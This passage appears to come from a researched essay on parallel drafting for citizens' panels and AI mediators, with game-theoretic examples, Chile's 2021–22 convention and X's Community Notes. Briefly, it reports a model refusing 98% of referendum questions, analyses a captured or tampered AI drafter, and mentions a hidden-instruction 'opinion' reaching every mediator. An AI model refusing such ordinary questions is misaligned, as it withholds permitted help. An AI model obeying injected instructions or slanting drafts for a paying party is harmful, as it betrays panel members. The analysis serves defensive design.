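Competition pulls drafts toward what the panel wants even when the operators all lean the same way, if being chosen brings them a fee or a reputation. If operators at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 each write the draft they want, the panel's best option is 0.7. But if the operator at 0.8 would rather be chosen than get its way, it will write 0.65, and the others will have to respond.

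With three or more drafts, the winner can depend on how votes are counted. Suppose members' favourites are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the drafts are at 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. If each member votes for the closest draft, the outer two get 47.5% each and the middle one gets 5%. But in two-way votes the middle draft beats either of the others with 52.5%. A drafter who proposes the median therefore loses if the panel counts only first choices, but wins if it compares rankings in pairs, as the Schulze method does.

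### Drafters who care about the content, or collude

An operator that cares only about the final text doesn't mind whose draft wins. If all the operators are above the median, the most moderate one has no reason to move its draft closer to the median. If two operators are on opposite sides, at 0.2 and 0.8, and know exactly where the median is, their drafts still end up at the median, because each would rather concede a little than accept the other's draft.

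If the operators don't know where the median is, they don't move their drafts all the way to the middle. Suppose the median is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and each operator's loss is proportional to its distance from the final text. Moving towards the middle makes an operator more likely to win but makes winning worth less. The two effects balance with drafts at 0.3 and 0.7. If a straw poll narrows the range to between 0.45 and 0.55, the drafts move to those two points.

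Some distance between the drafts can be useful, though, when nobody knows what the panel wants. With drafts at 0.3 and 0.7, the winner is on average 0.1 from the median member's favourite, which is no worse than if both operators had guessed 0.5. Drafts at 0.4 and 0.6 would halve that average to 0.05, because the panel could pick the closer one.

Collusion removes the benefit of having several drafters. Two operators might agree that one will write 0.8 and the other 0.95, so that the panel picks 0.8, as it would with a single drafter. Either operator could break the agreement and win with 0.7, but it would lose the other's help on later topics. Such agreements are therefore easier to keep when the same few operators meet repeatedly.

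Letting members submit their own drafts makes collusion harder. In Chile's Constitutional Convention of 2021–22, any group of 8 to 16 delegates could propose articles under the rules of procedure (Convención Constitucional, 2022). On a citizens' panel, a handful of members who submitted a draft at 0.5 would defeat the two operators.

*Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (2025) proposes that elected legislators write rival bills and that large juries drawn by lot choose among them. Legislators want to win as well as to get the policy they prefer, so they have a reason to write bills closer to what the jury wants. The two randomly drawn groups of citizens that Gersbach and Valkanova suggest could also write their drafts at the same time. But neither group would then have to worry about a later drafter, and ordinary citizens gain little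 from having their draft chosen. The pull towards the median would therefore depend mostly on whether the two groups happened to fall on opposite sides of it.

### The editor of a merged draft

Suppose three operators each write a recommendation with ten clauses, and an editor picks one version of each clause. The editor can choose among 59,049 different texts without writing a word.

If the panel then votes only on the merged text, the editor becomes the setter, and merging can restore the proposal power that parallel drafting removed. With drafts at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and a reversion of 0.1, an editor who prefers 0.8 can use that draft's position in the merged text, and it will pass, even though the draft at 0.5 would have won a contest among the three.

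Several checks are available, and each misses something:

- **Tracked sources.** The editor marks which draft each sentence came from. Members can then spot additions but not omissions, so the editor should also list every clause left out and say why. Chile's commissions had a similar duty. Their reports had to include minority proposals, ordered by the votes they had received, and reasons for accepting or rejecting the public's suggestions.
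- **Authors' sign-off.** If every author can veto the merged text, power moves to the one closest to the reversion. The operator at 0.2 would refuse anything above 0.3. It is safer to ask authors only whether the editor has kept their meaning, and to print their objections.
- **A second editor.** Another editor merges the same drafts without seeing the first result. Where the two texts differ, the panel can see that the drafts did not dictate the choice. But two editors with the same leaning may make the same choices.

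The panel can also keep the original drafts on the ballot and require the merged text to beat each of them. If one draft is at 0.5, the editor can't win with any other stance. If the only drafts are at 0.2 and 0.8, the editor can win with anything in between, so the check limits the editor more when at least one draft is close to the center.

### Separate bodies to draft, merge and decide

*Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition* (Bouricius, 2013) proposes a legislature in which one body merges several drafts into a single bill. For each topic, volunteers form as many "Interest Panels" of about a dozen people as their numbers allow, and each panel writes a proposal. A "Review Panel" of perhaps 150 people, drawn by lot from those willing to serve, holds hearings, then combines and amends the proposals to produce the bill. Its members serve for about three years and can't choose their subject,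 which makes it harder for an interest group to fill the panel. A "Policy Jury" of at least 400 people, drawn by lot for that bill alone, then hears arguments for and against it and votes by secret ballot without discussion.

Bouricius expects the drafters to moderate their proposals because a different body decides whether to pass them. The setter model gives a reason to doubt this. The jury votes on a single bill, so if the existing law is bad, the Review Panel could propose something far from what the jury prefers and still win its approval.

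The Review Panel's size and random selection offer better protection. If people's preferred positions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the median of 150 randomly drawn people lies within about 0.08 of the population's median 95% of the time. For a dozen people, the margin is about 0.25. As editor, the panel would therefore usually want something close to what the jury wants, provided that people willing to serve for three years resemble everyone else. Professional staff still have some influence over the wording, so Bouricius adds a council drawn by lot to judge the staff's fairness.

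The evidence for the design comes from uses of its separate parts. In Athens in the fourth century BCE, a council of 500 drawn by lot prepared business for the assembly, and new laws needed the approval of panels of 1,001 citizens, also drawn by lot. Bouricius's modern precedents are British Columbia's Citizens' Assembly on electoral reform of 2003–04 and a citizens' panel that worked on the budget of Canada Bay, a suburb of Sydney, in 2012. Both modern cases used a single randomly selected body, so neither tested a system in which one such body merges the drafts of others and another decides.

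### Clauses that pass separately and clash together

Dividing a text saves the most work, because no part is written or read twice. But the group may approve parts that contradict one another, even if each member's views are consistent.

Suppose nine members vote on three recommendations, each written by a different mediator: extend the tram line, keep taxes and fares as they are, and cut no other service. The money for the tram can come only from higher taxes or fares, or from cuts to other services, so the city can follow any two of the recommendations but not all three.

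| Members | Extend the tram | No higher taxes or fares | No cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 to 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 7 to 9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Passes 6–3 | Passes 6–3 | Passes 6–3 |

The panel has now adopted a plan that no member supports and the city can't carry out. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this kind of problem a discursive dilemma. Their examples include a political party that promises tax cuts in January and more defence spending in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut everything else.

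They proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a voting rule accepts any combination of views that a consistent person could hold, counts all members equally and treats all propositions alike. If the agenda contains at least two separate propositions and the claim that both are true, no such rule can always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgments. A group can avoid this only by giving up one of these requirements.

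One way to avoid contradictions among *k* linked clauses is to require more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes for each. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members then oppose any adopted clause, so the opponents of all *k* clauses together can't make up the whole group. At least one member therefore supports every clause, and since that member's views are consistent, the clauses are too. Each clause needs more than two-thirds of the votes when three are linked and more than 90% when ten are, and with a quota that high the group may adopt very little.

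Another way is to settle some clauses first and let the rest follow from them. In the tram example, this gives a consistent plan, but the order decides which plan it is:

| The panel votes first on | What follows for the remaining question |
|---|---|
| The tram and no higher taxes or fares | Cut other services |
| The tram and no cuts | Raise taxes or fares |
| No higher taxes or fares and no cuts | Don't extend the tram |

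Whoever sets the order of votes therefore has proposal power without drafting anything, and so does anyone the group appoints to settle contradictions. List and Pettit describe such an appointment as giving up equal treatment of members.

The problem disappears if the members can be ordered in a line so that, on every clause, all the supporters are at one end. Majority votes then always match the views of the median member, which are consistent. Discussion may bring a panel closer to such an ordering, but none exists in the tram example, because each pair of groups sides against the third on some clause.

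### Chile's seven commissions

Chile divided the drafting on a much larger scale. After mass protests in 2019, voters elected 155 delegates to a convention that had a year to write a new constitution. Every delegate sat on one of seven thematic commissions, which had 15 to 33 members each and drafted the articles on their own subjects. A commission adopted articles by simple majority, but each article then needed two-thirds of all delegates, or 104 votes, in the plenary. An article that fell short could usually be revised and resubmitted once. By List and Pettit's formula, the 104-vote threshold rules out contradictions among three linked articles but not among four.

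Ginsburg and Álvarez (2023), in *It's the procedures, stupid*, argue that the commissions were also unrepresentative of the convention. Delegates applied for the subjects they cared about, and places were filled by lot only when too many applied. The median member of a commission could therefore hold views far from those of the delegates whose votes decided the matter in the plenary.

Contradictions appeared long before the convention ended. In April 2022, Monitor Constitucional's *La Comisión de Armonización* (2022), a bulletin that tracked the convention, found that articles defined the state as "plurinational" or "intercultural" depending on which commission had written them. Approved articles on regional government mentioned a Territorial Council, a chamber that the commission on the political system had renamed. One article gave rights only to individuals, Indigenous peoples and nature,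 but others also gave them to companies and associations.

Under the rules, two liaisons from each commission were to look for overlaps on shared themes such as gender and decentralisation. In March the liaisons asked the convention's leaders for permission to flag duplicates more generally. The leaders refused, saying the technical secretariat and a future harmonisation committee would do that. According to Monitor Constitucional, the secretariat had so far done little of this work, and the committee did not yet exist.

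### What the harmonisation committee could change

The committee had 40 members and could start only once the full draft was ready. It could report contradictions and recommend solutions, suggest corrections to grammar and legal drafting, and propose an order for the articles. It could not "alter, modify or replace" an approved article, and its advice was not binding. Other delegates had five days to propose alternatives, which needed at least 16 signatures, and any correction needed the votes of two-thirds of the plenary. Because the commissions were running late, the committee's start moved from April to 17 May, which left it a little over three weeks.

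El Llanquihue's *Secretaría técnica detectó casi 100 incongruencias en el borrador de la Constitución* (2022) describes a 542-page report from the technical secretariat with 97 observations about coherence. One observation was that an article passed by 107 votes to 43 required Indigenous peoples' consent on matters affecting their rights, while another required only that the state consult them. Some delegates wanted to delete "consent". Others replied that the two articles covered different situations and did not conflict. Hernán Larraín, a delegate on the right, warned that changing an approved article would break the rules and could reopen everything. To decide whether the articles conflicted, delegates had to decide what the articles meant, which was the original political dispute.

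In a second case, the search for gaps at the harmonisation stage gave supporters of a defeated clause another chance to propose it, though the committee could not impose it. El Mercurio de Valparaíso's *Rechazan quorum de 4/7 para reformas, que podrán ser por iniciativa popular* (2022) reported that in May the plenary had rejected a clause requiring four-sevenths of parliament for constitutional amendments. The remaining article mentioned a quorum without specifying one. According to El Llanquihue, an ordinary majority would therefore have been enough. Several groups on the left proposed four-sevenths again as a matter of consistency, and Larraín objected that the plenary had already debated the question and voted. In late June, El Sur's *Convención queda lista para disolverse* (2022) reported that the plenary had approved the four-sevenths rule after all, in a final text of 388 articles.

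Monitor Constitucional suggested letting the committee correct the text directly, subject to approval by two-thirds of the plenary. The two-thirds rule would have given its members a reason to seek the same majority among themselves first. The power to correct the text would have made the committee a stronger editor, so its membership would have mattered more. Holders of the seats reserved for Indigenous peoples made up 11% of the convention but were guaranteed 17.5% of the committee. Before the drafting began, El Mercurio Legal's *Apuntes constituyentes* (2021) had instead proposed a committee to check the drafts as they emerged. This seems better for a panel, because members can change a clause more easily before they have voted on it.

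Ginsburg and Álvarez put more weight on the lack of a final vote on the whole text. Delegates had avoided one because they feared a minority would use it as a veto. In the tram example, a final vote would at least have shown the members that none of them supported the full plan.

In September 2022, 62% of Chilean voters rejected the proposed constitution. Ginsburg and Álvarez mainly blame the procedures, but they acknowledge other explanations, including the content of the draft, the behaviour of delegates and misinformation. They also call the draft relatively coherent, considering how the convention produced it. Chile is therefore good evidence that divided drafting creates contradictions, but it does little to show that contradictions cause voters to reject a draft.

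### Reading time and rounds

The estimates below of how much time members spend on extra drafts assume that each text is 2,000 words long, or roughly twenty recommendations of 100 words each, and that members read carefully at 200 words a minute and take another five minutes to compare two texts. In a contest, members compare every pair of drafts. In a merger, they read all the drafts and compare each one with the merged text.

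A round is a session that ends in a vote or in instructions to the editor. A contest among three drafts takes two rounds, one to rank them and one to ratify the winner. A contest among six drafts takes a third round to make a shortlist. Merging drafts takes two rounds, one to instruct the editor and one to ratify the result.

The last column shows what the panel gains by giving the average distance between the median and the closest draft. This assumes that each drafter's preferred position is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of the others, and that each drafter proposes that position. With *k* drafts, the average distance is 1/(2(*k* + 1)).

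| Drafts | Contest, minutes per member | Contest, rounds | Merger, minutes per member | Merger, rounds | Closest draft to the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | – | – | 0.25 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 | 55 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 135 | 3 | 100 | 2 | 0.07 |

Going from one draft to three halves the distance and takes 35 extra minutes in a contest. Going from three to six brings the text only about 0.05 closer and takes another hour and a half. For a panel of 150, a contest among six drafts would take about 340 hours of members' time, compared with 25 for a single draft. Two drafters may be enough to reach the median if they compete to be chosen. Six may be no better than one if they all lean the same way.

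A panel can reduce the burden by dividing the first reading among its members. If each of 150 members reads two of the six drafts, chosen at random, every draft has 50 readers. The panel then shortlists three drafts for everybody to read, so each member spends at most 70 minutes reading in total.

A text divided among several drafters takes only ten minutes to read, but somebody also has to check its parts against each other. Twenty recommendations make 190 pairs, and at half a minute per pair, checking them takes about an hour and a half. The 388 articles of Chile's 2022 draft constitution make 75,078 pairs, which would take one person more than 600 hours at the same speed.

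## AI drafters run by separate operators

Reading several mediators' drafts is worth a panel's time only if the drafts differ in ways that matter to its members. Drafts from three operators might differ only slightly in wording.

### Many candidates from one system

The Habermas Machine already produces many drafts for each question. In trials published in 2024 with groups of up to five people, its developers, Tessler and colleagues, found that the statements it revised after members' criticism won more approval than the first versions, even after allowing for the extra time and effort people had put in. The groups also ended up less divided than before. The initial statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minority views more than proportional weight.

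The developers also found that the simulated election contributed more to the statements' popularity than any other part of the system. The model that predicted the votes was small and dated, but it did better than a large general-purpose model because the developers had trained it on participants' real rankings. A new operator could build a mediator that writes drafts cheaply with ordinary chatbots, but it would probably need similar data to choose among them equally well, and that may be expensive.

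All the candidates come from one operator's system, and adding more of them does little to correct its bias. Suppose the median member of the panel wants 0.5, but the system's candidates follow a bell curve centered on 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The candidate closest to the median member's position would be at about 0.60 on average with 32 candidates, and still at about 0.56 with 320. The members might never see that candidate, because the same operator's model selects which ones to show them.

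In their January 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues suggest letting members see and correct the rankings that the system predicts for them, which would make the ranking step easier to check. For large groups, they describe a method in which a thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Separate operators could serve separate tables, so that each shaped only part of the material, but whoever ran the final stage would have an editor's power over the whole text. The assessment leaves open who should train and run such a system.

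On Habermolt, a platform where AI agents deliberate for absent users, the users' agents write the statements instead of a central model. Low and colleagues compared these statements with ones written by a single model. An AI judge read each user's profile and opinion, then chose between the statement under test and a baseline that one model had written in one go. The table shows how often the statement under test won.

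| How the statement came about | Judge: GPT-5.4 mini | Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Users' agents wrote candidates and ranked them | 62% | 93% |
| One model wrote 15 deliberately different candidates, and the agents ranked them | 24% | 36% |
| One model wrote one statement, with instructions to be specific | 26% | 87% |

Both judges rated the agents' own candidates as more representative of users than the winner among 15 written by a single author. The comparison is not entirely even, because the agents had weeks to add candidates, and it covers only ten deliberations. The agents that Habermolt hosts all run on the same model, so differences between models can explain little of their advantage. Having each author write for a different person seems more likely to have helped.

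Running agents on separate systems did not make their opinions more varied. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Opinions scored 0.745 when agents ran on the platform's own servers and 0.747 when users ran them elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. When agents first interviewed their users about the topic, similarity fell to 0.649, but this figure is based on only 33 opinions. Users can correct what their agents write, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion.

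### Shared mistakes

Operators who use different models may still produce drafts with the same faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses records from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
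|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Using models from different companies reduced shared errors surprisingly little. On Helm, two models from the same company shared a wrong answer only about two percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect, since more accurate models made more similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both erred, although neither company had announced any connection between the two models. A panel chosen by company name alone could therefore include two nearly identical drafters.

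Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers had ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. If mediators overlook the same unusual opinions as often as these models rejected the same applicants, a point missing from one draft will often be missing from the others too, and members could not then spot the omission by comparing drafts.

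### Similar ideas and similar politics

Unlike the answer to a multiple-choice question, a group statement can take many acceptable forms. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, collecting 50 answers from each model to each request. They compared the answers by converting them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page, and models from DeepSeek and OpenAI described a phone case in several identical phrases.

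These scores are less alarming than they look. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that the original study compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. There was still some convergence, since pairs in the original study passed a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did.

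The most famous example in this debate is a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues gave it to 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. People have made this comparison since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people make it today. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that did include people. It found that models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

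Political slant matters more directly to a panel than metaphors do. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) placed eight models from seven companies on a political map according to which arguments they mentioned, put first and developed at length. Every model fell in the libertarian-left quadrant by all three measures. Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) reports a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the questions, though the average ratings for Google's and DeepSeek's models were indistinguishable from neutral.

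Writing tasks come closest to what a mediator does. Before Sweden's election in September 2026, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, had models from six companies write speeches, letters, policy briefs and other texts on 107 policy proposals. An AI classifier scored each text from −2, entirely against the proposal, to +2, entirely for it. The models' average scores across the proposals correlated strongly:

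| Model | Average correlation with the other five |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.82 |
| Claude | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek | 0.81 |
| Mistral | 0.79 |
| ChatGPT | 0.77 |
| Grok | 0.63 |

ChatGPT differed from the others mainly by writing balanced texts. Grok took a different side from the others on some issues. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, it averaged 1.2 in favour, while the other five averaged about zero. A panel with a Claude-based mediator would therefore get a more distinct draft by adding Grok than by adding Gemini. Which draft would be better depends on where the panel's median lies.

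Models may agree less once a question becomes concrete. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the questionnaire that candidates for the Swiss parliament fill in. The leading models from 19 families agreed with one another more (92.3%) than members of the same party did (88.6%). Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real referendums, but left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the results because it refused 98% of the questions in the main version of the test. Most of the other eight sided with centre parties instead of the left, and they differed widely in their attitude to change. Grok voted yes on three of the 48 proposals and Mistral's model on eight, whether the proposals were progressive or conservative. A shared lean on a questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to how several mediators would draft a recommendation on city traffic.

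Different instructions can also lead similar models to write different drafts. In the Swedish study, models told to argue against a proposal did so at least 97% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for an unexpected metaphor cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, although the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. In the American study, readers found answers less slanted when the researchers had told the model to be neutral. So operators who answer to different groups and write their own instructions may add more variety than operators who only buy their models from different companies.

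### What five similar drafters are worth

Suppose an editor merges several drafts by averaging their positions. A draft's bias is its distance from the median member's favourite, positive on one side and negative on the other. Assume that each drafter's bias varies equally from topic to topic and is zero on average, and that any two drafters' biases have a correlation of ρ. If one draft's bias has a variance of σ², the average of *m* drafts has a variance of σ²(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)/*m*. Averaging *k* independent drafts would give σ²/*k*, so the *m* drafts count as

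*m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five drafters whose biases correlate at 0.6 therefore count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5.

| Drafters merged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

If a single draft is typically 0.2 from the median, merging five independent drafts reduces the distance to 0.09. If the drafts' errors have a correlation of 0.6, merging five reduces it only to 0.16, and doubling the number of drafters to ten makes almost no difference. Three drafters with a correlation of 0.3 do better than any number with a correlation of 0.6.

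The value of 0.6 is only an illustration. Bruinsma and colleagues' correlations are between positions, and two models may support the same proposal because the arguments for it are good. The 60% on Helm is a rate of agreement, not a correlation. To estimate ρ for mediators, researchers would need to know what each panel wanted and how far each mediator's draft was from it. The formula also leaves out any lean that all the drafters have on every topic. If all five are 0.1 too high every time, their average will also be 0.1 too high.

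It also does not describe a lottery, which picks one draft, so the text is typically 0.2 from the median whether or not the operators are similar. In a vote among the drafts, similar operators do harm by leaving the panel without a good option. One operator who differs in the right direction is enough to fix this.

### One captured drafter among five

Correlated errors are unintentional, but an operator may also change its drafts on purpose because an interest group pays it, or somebody may tamper with its model. Suppose five operators would honestly write drafts at 0.40, 0.45, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.60, with the median member at 0.5 and the reversion at 0.1. A construction firm captures the operator at 0.53 and has it write 0.80 instead.

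In a lottery with a single ratification vote, the captured draft has a one in five chance of being drawn. If drawn, it passes because the median member prefers it to the reversion. Over ten separate recommendations, the firm would get its way on two on average, and it has an 89% chance of getting its way on at least one. If the members compare all five drafts in pairs, the draft at 0.52 wins with or without the capture. If an editor averages the drafts, the capture moves the text from 0.50 to 0.55 every time. Averaging also rewards exaggeration, since the firm could have its operator write 1.0 and move the text to 0.59. An editor who takes the median position leaves the text at 0.52.

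The last column of the table shows a wider capture, in which the operators at 0.40, 0.53 and 0.60 all rent the same model and someone makes it write 0.80 for all three.

| Procedure | No capture | One captured | Three captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, average result | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Lottery, chance of a text at 0.80 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Vote among the drafts | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Merger by averaging | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
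| Merger by middle position | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

A vote works as long as one good draft survives, but taking the middle position works only if a majority of drafters are honest. The lottery makes the firm win less often without reducing what it gets when it wins. If the panel can reject a draft and draw again, patient members may refuse 0.80, and the lottery then does better than in the table. If the captured operator also edits the merged text and the panel votes only on the result, the firm still gets 0.80.

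An attacker may not need to capture any operator. All five mediators read the same opinions, so one "opinion" containing hidden instructions reaches them all. If their models react to it in the same way, the panel is in the situation shown in the last column, or a worse one.

The vote protects the overall position better than the details. The firm could have its operator write a draft at 0.50, which would win, and add a clause exempting construction traffic. Members who read the other four drafts would at least see that no other operator had included this exemption. Under a lottery, they would have only one draft to read, so they would get no such warning.

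### Models as editors and judges

A panel with little time might let another model merge the drafts. Most evidence on merging concerns the quality of answers rather than their slant. In 2024, Junlin Wang and colleagues introduced Mixture-of-Agents, in which several models answer a question, other models read all the answers and write improved ones, and a final model combines these. A mixture of openly available models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which an AI judge compares answers, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.5%.

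Wenzhe Li and colleagues replied in 2025 with *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. They merged several answers from the single best model, a method they called Self-MoA. It beat the mixture of different models by 6.6 percentage points on the same test, because weaker models lowered the average quality of the answers being merged. An editor who cares only about quality might therefore ask the best operator for five drafts and drop the other four operators, but that would give one operator control of the whole text, which the panel wanted to avoid. Choosing only strong models for a panel may also reduce independence, since Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share more of their mistakes.

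A model that judges drafts has its own biases. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models tend to favour their own text, so researchers often use a different model as the judge. This may not be enough, because Kim and colleagues found that a model marking other models' answers overrated those less accurate than itself. It counted a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. The effect was often especially large for models from the judge's own company. The judge also underrated models that were more accurate than itself. An AI editor could likewise keep errors it shares with a draft and remove correct statements it believes to be wrong.

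The choice of judge can strongly affect which draft wins. In the Habermolt comparison, the statement from one model instructed to be specific won 26% of comparisons under one judge and 87% under the other. Low and colleagues had at first used only a GPT model to judge texts by GPT and Gemini models. The results varied considerably depending on which model had written which text, so they had one model write all the new texts and added a second judge. A panel whose operators use different models can't solve the problem by having one model write every draft. Its members can instead rank the drafts themselves and use a model only to point out where the drafts differ.

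### AI writers on X's Community Notes

On the social network X, separately run AI drafters already compete for the approval of human raters. Community Notes lets volunteers attach short notes to misleading posts. A note becomes public once enough raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and AI systems write notes while only people rate them, and X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025.

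Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme for X's parent company, describe the rules for AI writers in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). Anybody with a verified account can enter a writer, which must pass three automatic checks on its 50 latest notes. At least 95% must contain a working link, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and a model trained on past ratings must classify enough of them as relevant and free of opinion. Of 65 accounts that started this process, 32 went on to publish a note and 19 were still active in June 2026.

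After that, X sets a writer's daily allowance by its score, which is the number of notes raters found helpful minus the number they found unhelpful, divided by the number of notes. Notes that few people have rated don't count against the writer. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. The formula gives operators a reason to write notes that people on both sides will accept, much as competition for votes draws rival drafts towards the median.

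Helpful notes per day rose by 86% in the first year, an increase that Miller and colleagues attribute partly to AI writers. AI writers have also covered posts that people had not written notes on. Of the posts that received a helpful note in June 2026, 42% had only notes by AI writers, 30% had only notes by people, and the rest had both.

Acceptance rates are harder to compare. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested one AI writer from outside the company. Raters found 13.07% of its notes helpful, compared with 18.02% of the notes by people in the same sample. But they rejected 1.12% of its notes as unhelpful, compared with 4.13% of people's. The AI writer posted later than people, so its notes had less time to collect ratings. It still had a higher acceptance rate than about 85% of individual human writers.

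Despite the competition, drafting is concentrated among a few operators. X's own system, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those that raters approved. These shares imply that its notes were about one and a half times as likely to be approved as everyone else's. It also published first on 60% of the posts for which it and another writer both proposed notes. Renée DiResta, a researcher who built her own AI writer, reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X runs all six AI accounts that dominate the programme. If the daily allowance applies to each account separately, an operator with six accounts can submit up to 3,000 notes a day.

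Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer passes the same checks as everyone else and uses only the public interface. They described its design in detail in September 2026, and X's parent company has released its code for anyone to use. Outside operators can therefore copy most of the system. They may not be able to copy its main asset, a version of Grok that the company trained further on Community Notes data and uses as one of the system's two writing models, because X's terms forbid others to train large general-purpose models on its content. DiResta also found unequal access to evidence. Many government websites block automated visitors, and her bot would have to pay X to read election officials' posts there.

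X also sets the entry tests, the allowances and the formula that turns ratings into a decision, so it controls the pool of drafters and also supplies the largest one. Raters limit this power, because a slanted note should fail if people on one side object. But raters can't choose a note that nobody wrote, and on the many posts with only AI notes, they had no human-written note to compare them with.

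Requiring opponents to agree also has a drawback. DiResta describes false claims that officials had rigged the count against a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. Both people and AI systems wrote corrections, but none won enough support from both sides to appear. Community Notes thus works like a group with a high quota, in which bad drafts seldom pass but the reversion, here a false post without a note, often survives.

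Parallel drafting on a panel would differ from Community Notes in two ways. A note corrects somebody else's post, and raters can check it against a source, while a recommendation expresses what the panel wants. X also has many raters who judge notes in their own time, so nobody has to read them all, whereas every panel member would have to read at least the finalists.

### Comparisons that are still missing

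The trials of the Habermas Machine used a single system, Habermolt's agents each spoke for one user, and Community Notes has no drafting turns. None of them gave the same opinions to several separately run mediators and compared a lottery, a rota, a vote and a merger. The studies of similarity between models did not involve panels. It is therefore unknown how much drafts by separate operators would differ on a real question, or whether members would notice a captured operator.

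A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could collect opinions from many small groups, have five operators draft for all of them, and randomly assign each group a method for reaching a final text. They could secretly instruct one operator to favour a position and tell the participants afterwards. Members would rank all the drafts, and the researchers could use these rankings to see which drafts each group preferred and to estimate the correlation between the operators' biases.

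None of these studies put AI agents into Baron and Ferejohn's game either, so they don't show whether agents would bargain more as the theory predicts or more like the students in the laboratory. This matters for platforms such as Habermolt, where agents vote as well as draft. If an agent accepts any share worth more than what it expects from another round, the drafter gets the predicted advantage. But the students refused small shares partly because they seemed unfair, and an agent trained on human text might do the same.
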